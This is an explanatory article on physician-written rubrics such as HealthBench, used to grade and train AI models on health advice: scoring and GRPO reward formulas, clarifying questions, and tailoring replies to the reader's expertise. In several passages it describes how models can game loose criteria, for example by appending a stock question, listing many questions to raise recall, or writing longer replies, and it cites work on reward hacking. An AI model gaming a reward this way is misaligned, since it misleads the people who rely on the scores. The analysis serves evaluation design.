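# Rewarding Clarifying Questions and Calibrated Uncertainty in AI Health Advice

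## Physician-written rubrics as tests and as rewards

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to an OpenAI figure reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*. Researchers long tested the language models behind such products on medical exam questions with one right option, but many now use rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria with point values that applies to one conversation and is usually written by physicians. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria a reply meets. Some criteria reward a model for asking about a missing fact or for saying how sure it is, while others reward it for covering everything in a single reply. Because the result is a number, developers can use it to train models as well as test them, and training makes a model do more of whatever earns points.

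Suppose a parent writes that their child has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give, without stating the child's age or weight. Children's doses depend on weight or age, so no single figure is right, and in a baby of a few weeks the fever is itself a reason to see a doctor. A model can answer anyway, by guessing at a typical child or by listing the dose for every weight band, though a full list leaves a tired parent to find the right row. It can ask for the child's age and weight and give no advice until the parent replies, but this delays the advice, and some parents will not reply. Or it can give what advice it can, say that the dose depends on weight, and ask for the weight in the same message (an answer-and-ask reply). Whoever writes the rubric has to decide which of these behaviours earn points, and how many.

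### What HealthBench contains

The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with a single message and some with several turns, and each ends on a message from the user. The model under test writes the next reply, which is graded without any further response from the user, so any question the model asks goes unanswered. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians worked across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Language models generated most of the conversations, but some prompts came from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and others were developed from search queries.

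HealthBench includes questions like the parent's. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) sorted 3,692 HealthBench queries by what the user wanted and counted 729 about medication, including 170 about dosing.

OpenAI sorts the benchmark's conversations by theme, which is the kind of situation the model faces, and its rubric criteria by axis, which is the kind of behaviour a criterion grades. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists seven themes: emergency referrals, context-seeking, global health, health data tasks (such as summarising notes), expertise-tailored communication, responding under uncertainty, and response depth (whether a reply has the right amount of detail). Context-seeking means noticing that a fact needed for good advice is missing and asking the user for it, so the parent's message would fall under that theme. Its rubric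 could still include criteria from any of the five axes.

| Axis | What its criteria grade |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct facts in line with current medical knowledge, and signals of uncertainty where the evidence is unclear |
| Completeness | Presence of every important step, risk and next action |
| Context awareness | Fit to the user's role, region and earlier messages, and clarifying questions where something is missing |
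| Communication quality | Clear structure and a suitable level of technical language |
| Instruction following | Compliance with the format or task the user set, without loss of safety |

Asking clarifying questions counts toward context awareness, and signalling uncertainty counts toward accuracy. A higher accuracy score may therefore mean that a model got more facts right or that it hedged better, and the axis score alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a model can raise its context awareness score by picking up cues already in the conversation, without asking anything. Ravichandran and colleagues add to the confusion by defining the axis as context awareness but labelling it "Context Seeking", the name of a theme, in their results table. A theme score for context-seeking covers everything the model did in those conversations, including correct doses and tidy formatting.

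Two subsets of HealthBench are also used on their own. HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive criterion that physicians agreed on, and it is meant to test for failures about which there is little dispute. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for the leading models at the time of release. Scores on HealthBench Hard vary widely. Ravichandran and colleagues list 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.46 for GPT-5, and claim 0.68 for a retrieval-based assistant that their own company sells.

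### From verdicts to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe something a good reply does. Negative criteria describe a fault, so a reply that "meets" one loses points. The score divides the points of all met criteria by the sum of the positive points:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k p_k\, m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the point value of criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The version that Ravichandran and colleagues describe finally clips the result to between 0 and 1.

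Suppose a made-up rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one fault worth −8. A reply that meets the first and third criteria scores 14/20, or 0.7, if it avoids the fault, and 6/20, or 0.3, if it commits it. A reply that only commits the fault scores −0.4, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as an empty reply.

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of scoring compensatory, since points from one criterion make up for points missed on another and no minimum applies. Their own benchmark has 30 equally weighted criteria per case and gives no credit until a reply meets 10 of them. They chose 10 after physicians answered 285 of the cases and a second group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 criteria.

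That is a surprisingly low figure, and OpenAI has also published a low score for doctors. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected the 525 cases in HealthBench Professional, a later test for clinicians' questions, from 15,079 conversations. Replies by doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100 on it, against 48.1 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Both tests favour hard cases by design, and most of the physicians in Zheng and colleagues' pool were still residents, so neither number is a fair measure of doctors. But physicians evidently list much more when writing a checklist than they include when writing an answer. Reply length may also affect the scores. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that length can influence automated grading, and that the official HealthBench Professional score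 adjusts for it.

Rubric scores depend on the grader. For HealthBench, OpenAI used its own model GPT-4.1 and checked its verdicts against those of physicians. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) repeated the check in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* and got a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 and 0.693 for the open model Kimi-K2-Instruct. Macro F1 measures agreement, with a maximum of 1, and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. Other teams change the grader for practical reasons. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive, so they used GPT-5 mini in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. HealthBench scores in two papers may therefore come from different graders, and because weaker graders tend to mark more generously, close comparisons between those scores are unreliable.

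### From a score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer or run the code. Health advice can't be checked this way. A reply to the parent can give the right dose and still omit the warning sign that should send them to hospital. Rubrics break a judgement that nobody can automate into a dozen smaller ones that a language model can attempt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, treats extending reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer as a more demanding use of rubrics than supplementing existing rewards.

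*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, is an early description of the method. Ye and colleagues, who published two months later, describe it as concurrent work, so several groups seem to have had the idea once HealthBench was out. For their medical experiments, Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions with reference answers. GPT-4o turned each answer into a rubric of, on average, seven or eight criteria, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

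They tried two ways of getting from rubric to reward. In the explicit version the grader judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with $c_j$ equal to 1 for a met criterion and weights $w_j$ of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall criteria. In the implicit version the grader sees the whole rubric at once and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench it beat training on a bare 1-to-10 rating, with no rubric in view, by up to 31% in relative terms.

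In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues tested physician-written criteria more directly. They set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. The model scored 34.8% when the reward came from the physicians' own rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics it had written without one. Training on a bare rating gave 23.9%, and imitating expert answers gave 20.4%. The gap between the first two scores is too small to read much into, but physicians' rubrics clearly had no large advantage over machine-written ones based on an expert's answer. Ye and colleagues, however, found that expert data trained models markedly better than synthetic data did. The two findings may be compatible, because Gunjal and colleagues replaced only the rubrics and kept HealthBench's conversations, whereas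 Ye and colleagues trained on synthetic samples modelled on the benchmark's, which changed the questions too.

Some teams use the HealthBench score itself as the reward. Ye and colleagues do so, clipping included. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a variant that also credits a reply for each fault it avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

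The $w_k$ are again the point values, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds. With the made-up rubric from above, the good reply gets (14 + 8)/28, or about 0.79, and the same reply with the fault gets 14/28, or 0.5. An empty reply gets 8/28, or about 0.29, because it avoids the fault, and a reply that only commits the fault gets 0, whereas the clipped test score was the same for both.

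### How the reward changes the model

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For one prompt, say the parent's message, the model writes several different replies. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16, Ye and colleagues 4. The grader scores every reply against the same rubric, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}{\operatorname{std}(S_1,\dots,S_G)}$$

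$S_i$ is the score of reply $i$, $G$ is the number of replies, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the group-relative advantage. The update raises the probability of every word in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it in replies with a negative one. A cap limits how far a single step can move the model. The process then repeats with new prompts.

Ye and colleagues use 32 prompts per step, with 4 replies to each and an average of 11 criteria per reply, so the grader must give about 1,400 verdicts before each model update. In their first runs, grading took 70 to 80% of the time of each step. This is why graders that need less compute remain tempting despite their errors.

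Four replies with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so the two middle replies contribute nothing to the update. If the scores are instead 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.44, the best reply leads by only one small criterion, yet its advantage rises to +1.7 because the formula divides by a much smaller standard deviation. When replies are otherwise alike, a few points for one extra item can determine which reply the update favors.

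A criterion therefore has an effect only where the replies in a group differ on it. If none of the sampled replies asks for the child's weight, none earns the points for asking, and the update cannot favour asking, however many points the physicians attached to it. Each reply also gets a single advantage for all its words, so a well-chosen question in an otherwise weak reply becomes less likely along with the rest.

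The same formula shows how much the credit for avoided faults matters. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive points in a rubric and $N$ the total size of the negative ones. With the same verdicts, the variant reward equals $(P S + N)/(P + N)$, where $S$ is the test score before clipping. For any one prompt, this only stretches and shifts the scores. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the stretch, so GRPO computes identical advantages from either reward unless the test score is clipped. Clipping gives all replies below zero the same score, while the variant still scores the less harmful ones higher. This could matter on hard conversations, where scores near zero are common.

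The experiments so far provide little evidence on whether it does. Every weight is positive in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues train on, so the second half of their formula is never used. Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from a set of machine-written rubrics and got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without them. They suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a reply is likely to contain. Physicians may well be better at predicting them.

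### A test that became training material

OpenAI published HealthBench as a test. Others have since trained on it, usually by splitting it into training and test sets. Ye and colleagues train on the 4,000 conversations outside the Hard subset and test on the 1,000 inside it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a random split of the same proportions. Some projects derive new rubrics from HealthBench. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) uses it as seed data for case-specific rubrics and leaves out the Hard samples, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) condenses its criteria into 29 general ones that can apply to many prompts.

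These splits keep a model from training on the conversations later used to test it, but they don't make the test independent. The training and test sets come from the same pool of physicians, follow the same themes and share the same habits of phrasing, so a model can learn what HealthBench rubrics tend to reward as well as learning about medicine. The same grader is also often used for both training and testing. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), GPT-4.1 supplies the reward for the reinforcement-learning baseline and grades the final test. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that training on some HealthBench conversations and testing on the rest amplifies their method's gains.

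## Criteria that reward asking for missing facts

Whoever writes a context-seeking criterion has to decide which fact is missing, whether it would change the advice, what wording in a reply counts as asking for it, and how many points asking earns. For the parent who wants a paracetamol dose, a physician might write "asks for the child's weight" and assign it 7 points. If any of these choices is careless, the criterion gives points to questions that help nobody, and training makes those questions more common.

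### Which facts are worth asking for

Almost every message leaves something out, so a useful criterion has to distinguish missing facts that matter, such as the weight of the parent's child, from those that don't, such as the child's school or hair colour. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes training a medical model partly on example replies that ask for missing information. The instructions for those replies limited the questions to information that "could materially change the answer".

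Decision theory has an exact version of this test, the value of information. Let $a$ stand for a piece of advice, $x$ for the missing fact, and $U(a,x)$ for how well the advice turns out when the fact is $x$. The most that asking can gain is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a U(a,x)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[U(a,x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected result when the adviser learns the fact and then chooses, and the second is the expected result of the best single guess. Suppose the child weighs either 10 or 20 kg with equal probability, and the right dose has a value of 1, too small a dose 0 and an overdose −5. If the adviser doesn't know the weight, the best choice is the smaller dose, with an expected value of 0.5. An adviser who knows the weight can always choose the right dose, for a value of 1. So $V$ is 0.5, and asking is worthwhile if the delay and bother reduce the value by less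 than that. If the same advice is best for every value of $x$, as it would be if $x$ were hair colour, $V$ is zero.

Physicians don't do this calculation when they write a rubric, but they are estimating the same quantity. It depends on the question as well as on the fact. If the parent had asked how to take the child's temperature, knowing the child's weight would have no value.

### What counts as asking

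A loose criterion and a specific one can give opposite verdicts on the same reply. The replies below are invented.

| Reply to the parent | "Asks a follow-up question" | "Asks for the child's weight" |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a typical dose, then "Is there anything else I can help with?" | Met | Not met |
| "How old is your child, and what strength is the medicine?" | Met | Not met |
| "Tell me the weight and I can work out the dose." | Not met, read literally | Met |
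| "How much does your child weigh?" and no advice | Met | Met |
| Fifteen questions, one of them about weight | Met | Met |

The loose criterion is a poor training reward because a model can meet it on every prompt by ending with the same polite question. The specific criterion prevents this, but it also rejects the reply that asks for age and strength, even though many medicine packs list children's doses by age and the parent could well end up with a safe dose. A better version would accept either fact. Neither criterion discourages the fifteen questions or requires advice for the meantime, so an answer-and-ask reply would need a separate criterion for its advice.

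HealthBench's rubrics include criteria written for a single conversation, which can name the missing fact, and 34 consensus criteria, which can't because each applies to many conversations. One consensus criterion, which *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reproduces in full, instead defines asking by its purpose. A reply seeks context if it asks follow-up questions meant to gain information for a better next response, or if it states what information the user could helpfully provide. This excludes "Is there anything else I can help with?" and includes a request without a question mark. But it would also include a question about how the child has been sleeping, as long as the grader believes the model asked it to improve its next response.

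### When the user has said enough

The criterion that Han and Kim reproduce fails a reply for seeking context. A rubric needs such a criterion because a model rewarded only for asking would learn to ask every time. If the parent writes that the child is four, weighs 16 kg and has had no medicine today, asking for the weight again wastes a turn and suggests that the model ignored the message. HealthBench's consensus data therefore include tags, which physicians assigned in a separate process, that mark whether a conversation has enough context.

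Rubric writers can leave a needless question unscored, deduct points for it, or award points for not asking it. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example of the third approach, in which a clinician reports a deteriorating patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen levels are falling. The rubric gave 5 points for an early, clear emergency referral and 5 for a relevant reply that did not seek unnecessary context. Their assistant missed the referral and still scored 0.5.

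Awarding points for not asking a question raises the test score of every reply without one, whether the reply is good or bad. Even an empty reply would meet the literal wording of the criterion that Han and Kim quote. In GRPO training, as with credit for avoided faults, penalizing a question has the same effect as rewarding its absence unless the score is clipped.

Negated criteria can also cause grading errors. Han and Kim made up an exchange in which the user names the desk for collecting a document, says that this is all the information needed, and asks where to go. A bad reply asks which desk it is and what the document is. Two of the five models they were preparing as graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, marked this reply as "met". Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the reply had failed the criterion, but its verdict was still "met". One invented exchange doesn't give an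 error rate, but in training this mistake would reward the question that the criterion is meant to prevent. If the criterion described the fault directly ("asks for information the user has already given", −5 points), "met" would at least mean that the model had asked for that information.

Improving the wording may be hard without physicians. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the five HealthBench consensus criteria on which the graders disagreed most. The graders' combined agreement with physicians (macro F1) was 0.681 before the rewrite and 0.659 after it, a drop that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The negated criterion was not among the five, so this procedure would have left its wording unchanged.

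### How far physicians agree

The best evidence on how well physicians agree about these criteria comes from *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a reply met a consensus criterion. Each case combined one conversation, one reply and one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Among the seven groups of criteria, disagreement was highest for context-seeking (30.0%) and lowest for hedging (19.2%).

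Among 3,230 cases tagged for whether they included enough context, physicians disagreed in 35.3% of those without enough and 25.8% of those with enough. So even when physicians had agreed that information was missing, they often disagreed about whether a particular reply had addressed it. For example, they could easily disagree about a reply to the parent that mentions weight in passing but asks only about age. Borgohain and Mariathas find the same pattern with a broader set of tags, where disagreement was higher if more information could have reduced the uncertainty.

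Part of the gap may be a statistical effect, because disagreement is rare when nearly every reply passes. Borgohain and Mariathas found a disagreement rate of 1.9% where verdicts were almost unanimous, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were positive. If models fail more often when context is missing, some increase in disagreement would be expected. Differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%, while the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, so replacing the strictest physicians would hardly reduce disagreement.

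Automated evaluation has a similar problem. *JADE* (2026) tests an automated method with and without expert-derived "skills". The method did best on emergency referrals, where triage follows established protocols. Results on context-seeking were mixed, which *JADE* attributes to the fact that deciding when to seek clarification is subjective.

Clinical guidelines could in principle provide a firmer standard. *Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI treats patient outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional with guidelines and found support for 881, after first setting aside 150 criteria as non-clinical, including those for context-seeking and formatting. Setting them aside seems too hasty for many context-seeking criteria. For example, a guideline can confirm that a child's dose depends on weight, even if it can't be used to decide how many points a response should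 earn for asking the child's weight.

### A test made only of questions

In *Linking Knowledge to Care*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted part of HealthBench into ClinicalInquiryBench, which tests a model's questions separately from the rest of its reply. They kept the English conversations and had Claude 4 pick out the criteria that explicitly involve seeking more clinical information, such as symptoms or medical history. They dropped conversations without any such criterion. Claude 4 then reworded the remaining criteria as questions that a good reply should ask, each weighted by its HealthBench points. The paper does not describe any check of these questions by physicians.

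The result has 1,498 conversations, with about five weighted questions each. Sun and colleagues use 250 for development and 1,248 for testing.

| HealthBench theme | Conversations in HealthBench | Kept in ClinicalInquiryBench | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-seeking | 594 | 312 | 53% |
| Health data tasks | 477 | 239 | 50% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | 348 | 32% |
| Global health | 1,097 | 317 | 29% |
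| Emergency referrals | 482 | 132 | 27% |
| Response depth | 360 | 51 | 14% |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | 99 | 11% |

Four in five of the conversations where physicians wanted a question come from outside the context-seeking theme, so a score for that theme misses most of them. Almost half of the context-seeking conversations were excluded, some because they were not in English and others presumably because the user had already given enough context.

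The model under test writes all its questions at once, and Claude Sonnet judges which of the reference questions they cover. The score is weighted recall:

$$R = \frac{\sum_q w_q\, m_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

where $w_q$ is the weight of reference question $q$ and $m_q$ is 1 if the model asked it. Claude Sonnet, free to choose how many questions to write, produced 10 on average and reached 0.59 on the test set. With 20 questions it reached 0.64, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Google's medical model MedGemma-27B. Sun and colleagues' own method supplies Claude Sonnet with a graph of linked medical concepts and worked examples of difficult cases, and it scored 0.77 with the same number of questions.

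In one example, a parent asks how often to vaccinate a newborn according to the recommended schedule. The reference questions are which country the family lives in, since schedules differ by country, and which vaccines the baby has already had. The model's first attempts included asking what side effects to expect, which is a question for a doctor. Only the version with the difficult worked examples asked about the country.

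Weighted recall does not count questions that match nothing in the reference list. Sun and colleagues made this choice because a question can be clinically sensible without appearing there. But a model therefore loses no points for asking 20 questions instead of five, and few parents with a feverish child would work through 20. The filtering also removed the conversations in which physicians wanted no question, so a model would lose no points on this test for always asking one.

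### How current models do

When OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, models did poorly on context awareness and completeness, according to HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. Open models still had much room for improvement in 2026. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* shows that the general-purpose model Gemma-4-31B-IT scored 22.9 out of 100 on the context-seeking theme of HealthBench Hard, while KMed-31B, which NAVER built from it, scored 47.3. On the context awareness axis, Gemma-4-31B-IT scored 9.0 and KMed-31B scored 36.2.

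All four figures are for versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage. The team broke scores down by theme and axis only for these two models, not for the proprietary ones. KMed-31B scored 41.9 on HealthBench Hard as a whole, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same mode. GPT-5 mini graded the replies, and the scores are not corrected for the advantage of longer replies. They also don't measure how often any of these models asked a question.

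*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, only on accuracy and completeness, so asking for missing facts earned no points. The overviews received 35.2% of the available points across 495 context-seeking conversations, compared with 62.0% for emergency referrals and 19.5% for global health. Of the 335 overviews whose rubrics listed an accuracy fault, 14.3% contained at least one listed fault.

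*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models detect missing information. It used CARE-Bench, in which information about a patient arrives in stages. At each stage, a model must choose urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care or asking for more information. Asking was the right choice at 37 of the 135 points in the test set. Of those 37, GPT Sol chose it at 10, GPT Luna at 4, DeepSeek Flash at 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at none. Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions, chose it at 3.

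The researchers had turned reasoning off or down, and the models picked from a list instead of writing replies. Chatbots may do better in ordinary use, though probably not by a wide margin. CARE-Bench's original experiments used open-ended replies, and models still asked for missing facts in only 33.5% of the cases that called for it, according to You and colleagues.

You and colleagues then asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient. It now flagged 36 of the 37 points where information was missing, but also 53 or 54 of the 98 where nothing was missing, depending on the answer format. With a stricter threshold, chosen on other data, it found 26 of the 37 and raised 15 false alarms. Jev evidently had some ability to detect missing information, even though its choice of action did not show it. How often a model should ask depends on how bad a needless question is compared with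 a missed fact, and the points a rubric assigns are one way to set that balance.

### Emergencies, unknown facts and sensitive questions

In an emergency, advice to get help has to come before any question. If a grader can mark a criterion only as met or not met, order counts only when the criterion specifies it. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, and takes off 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. A reply that opened by asking how much clotting factor the patient had received could miss the 10 points for early advice even if it then told the user to call for help.

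Often the missing fact determines whether there is an emergency. You et al. counted 453 HealthBench conversations on emergency referrals in which a majority of physicians chose the same category. Of these, 180 were conditional emergencies, 139 were clear emergencies and 134 were non-emergencies. For conditional emergencies, HealthBench accepts either a question about the missing fact or advice that spells out the conditions. A reply to the parent can therefore say that a baby only a few weeks old needs to see a doctor now, and then ask the child's age. The warning protects a very young baby even if the parent never writes back.

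Some users can't supply the missing fact. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) warns that automated tests may overestimate how much models help, because they assume that users know which context to share. A user may also understand the question but not know the answer, like a parent who doesn't know their child's weight. A criterion could then give points for using a substitute, such as age, or for suggesting a way to find out, such as stepping on the scales with and without the child. It should also stop giving points for the question once the user has said that they don't know.

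Other users say they won't give more information, such as one in HealthBench who demands a final answer about the cause of a headache. Ravichandran and colleagues show two criteria for this conversation. One gives 5 points for suitable hedging and the other gives 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice, but neither gives points for asking another question.

When several facts are missing, a rubric can give more points for asking about the more important ones. A rubric for the parent might give 8 points for asking the child's weight, 7 for asking whether the child has already had paracetamol today, 5 for the strength of the medicine and 2 for the exact temperature. A reply with the two most important questions gets 15 of 22 points, and one with all four gets 22. Adding a question never lowers the score, so the weights alone don't teach a model to ask only the most important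 ones. The rubric writer could give points only for the two facts that matter most, and deduct points for asking more than three questions at once.

Questions about pregnancy, alcohol or sex should also come with a reason. Someone who asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, may not see why it matters whether they could be pregnant. The criterion "asks about pregnancy" gives the same points with or without an explanation. A single criterion that requires both would give no points for an unexplained question, even though it could prevent serious harm. Two criteria work better, with perhaps 6 points for raising pregnancy and 3 for giving the reason. The first could also accept a plain warning that anyone who is or might become pregnant should not take the drug without discussing it with the prescriber, so the user gets the essential advice without having to disclose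 anything.

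## Criteria that reward fitting the answer to the reader's expertise

A nurse and a patient can ask the same medical question and need different answers. HealthBench covers this under its theme of expertise-tailored communication, which Ravichandran and colleagues describe as checking whether a model adjusts its language and depth of explanation to a layperson or a health professional. Criteria under this theme can cover the reply's vocabulary, its level of detail, the knowledge it assumes, or whether the reader can act on the advice. For example, a patient can't order a blood test, and a ward nurse doesn't need to be told to see a doctor. These criteria fall under the communication quality, context awareness and completeness axes.

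### One question from two readers

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, and doctors check its effect with a blood test called the INR. Most patients aim for a result between 2 and 3, and a higher result means a higher risk of bleeding. Suppose a patient writes, "I'm on warfarin and my INR came back as 5.2. What should I do?" and a nurse writes, "Pt on warfarin, INR 5.2, no bleeding. Usual management?" Here are two invented rubrics.

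| For the patient | Points | For the nurse | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to ring the warfarin clinic today, before the next dose | 8 | Says to withhold one or two doses, then restart at a lower dose | 9 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need emergency care | 8 | Says when to repeat the INR | 6 |
| Explains what a high INR means | 4 | Suggests looking for a cause, such as a new antibiotic | 5 |
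| Gives instructions for changing the dose | −6 | Explains what a high INR means | −3 |

A reply written for one reader scores 20/20 on that reader's rubric and below zero, clipped to 0, on the other. A reply with all six wanted items also contains both faults, so it scores 14/20 (0.7) on the patient's rubric and 17/20 (0.85) on the nurse's. No reply can get full marks on both, because explaining the INR earns 4 points on one rubric and loses 3 on the other.

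Without the two negative criteria, the long reply would get full marks from both rubrics. A rubric therefore rewards tailoring only if it takes points off for length or for material the reader doesn't need.

### Completeness depends on the reader

The two rubrics share no positive criteria, so a complete answer for the patient contains nothing that the nurse's rubric requires. Anyone who lists the facts an answer must include is assuming a particular reader, even if they never name one.

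In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians check rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles. A language model uses these principles to write rubrics for new questions. Ten of them depend on whether the user is "professional" or "non-professional". Lay readers should get plain language and clear actions, while replies to professionals may use technical terms. The researchers also sort questions by task, but without distinguishing between lay and professional users. In their notes on medication questions, they advise against "prescribing-level dosing", which suits the patient on warfarin but would rule out the main thing the nurse asked for.

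Physicians also decide what lay readers need, but physicians and users often prefer different replies. Lyu and colleagues showed physicians pairs of replies that users had already compared, and the physicians chose the same reply as the user only 60 to 64% of the time. Users can prefer a reply that is medically wrong, so the disagreement doesn't show that the physicians erred. But lay users can probably judge better than physicians whether a reply is easy to understand.

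### Working out who is asking

Unless users state their job, a model has to infer their expertise from what they write. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes patients' questions as often short, in everyday words and missing important context, unlike exam questions, which are long and technical and include everything needed. But real clinicians don't write like exam questions. In the HealthBench conversation about drug-resistant tuberculosis, the clinician writes in lower case that the patient "is going downhill fast". The best clues to the clinician's expertise are the words "my patient" and the mention of supportive care.

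Earlier messages can help a model judge the reader's expertise. Someone who asked two messages ago what "INR" stands for is probably not a nurse. But a test loses this information if it passes only the last message to the model. *MDIA* reports that OpenAI's reference code does this, and that 115 of the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional contain follow-up messages from the user. Passing the whole conversation raised the score of *MDIA*'s system from 0.610 to 0.660. Much of the gain probably came from restoring the topic, since a request for "a table of permitted foods" means little without the diet it refers to. The gain therefore doesn't show how much earlier messages reveal about expertise.

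Vocabulary can also be a misleading sign of expertise. Fage‐Butler and Jensen (2015), in *Medical terminology in online patient–patient communication*, analysed two threads, about 14,000 words in total, from forums for thyroid patients. The patients wrote about "paratracheal lymph nodes", used initials such as TSH and RAI, and called their free thyroid hormones "frees". Fage‐Butler and Jensen describe this knowledge as vertical, meaning that it goes deep into one condition. A patient fluent in thyroid terms may still not know what an INR measures. It is also risky to assume that patients know little. Mahmoud and colleagues give an example of HealthBench's style criteria which states that non-professionals in the context concerned have low health literacy, and that would be a poor description of these forum users.

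A cardiac nurse whose father takes warfarin understands the INR but can't change his prescription, so she needs technical language and advice on what a relative can do. Vocabulary should depend on what readers know and recommended actions on what they can do, and a single label for expertise can't represent both. In Lyu and colleagues' method, GPT-5.1 must label the user as professional or non-professional before the rubric is written, with no option for "unclear". If the label is wrong, the rubric describes the wrong reader, and training rewards the model for writing to that reader.

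People don't always adapt well either. *Impact of Scientific Versus Emotional Wording of Patient Questions on Doctor-Patient Communication* describes a randomized experiment in which medical students answered patients' questions on an internet forum. The students replied more emotionally to emotional questions, but they used scientific terms no matter how the patient had worded the question. Missing data from 41 participants left the study slightly short of the sample size it needed, so it may have missed a small effect of scientific wording.

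Without instructions, recent models tend to write at too high a level for lay readers. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of US schooling a text requires:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

On MedQuAD, a set of medical questions and answers, GPT-5 scored 16.9 and Claude 14.3 on a readability formula. Both wrote harder text than the physicians, while the older models Mixtral and MedPaLM came close to the physicians' level. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so it rates "stent" and "sepsis" as easy words. A criterion for whether the reply explains its medical terms would better test whether a patient can follow it.

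### When the model can't tell

Suppose the message is just "Warfarin, INR 5.2, no bleeding. What now?" The model can guess who is writing, ask, or give a plain summary followed by technical detail. The invented rubrics would score these replies as follows.

| Reply | Score if a patient wrote | Score if a nurse wrote | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as if to a patient | 1.0 | 0 | Short |
| Answers as if to a nurse | 0 | 1.0 | Short |
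| Asks who is writing and gives no advice | 0 | 0 | One sentence, plus another turn |
| Plain summary, then technical detail | 0.7 | 0.85 | About twice a tailored reply |

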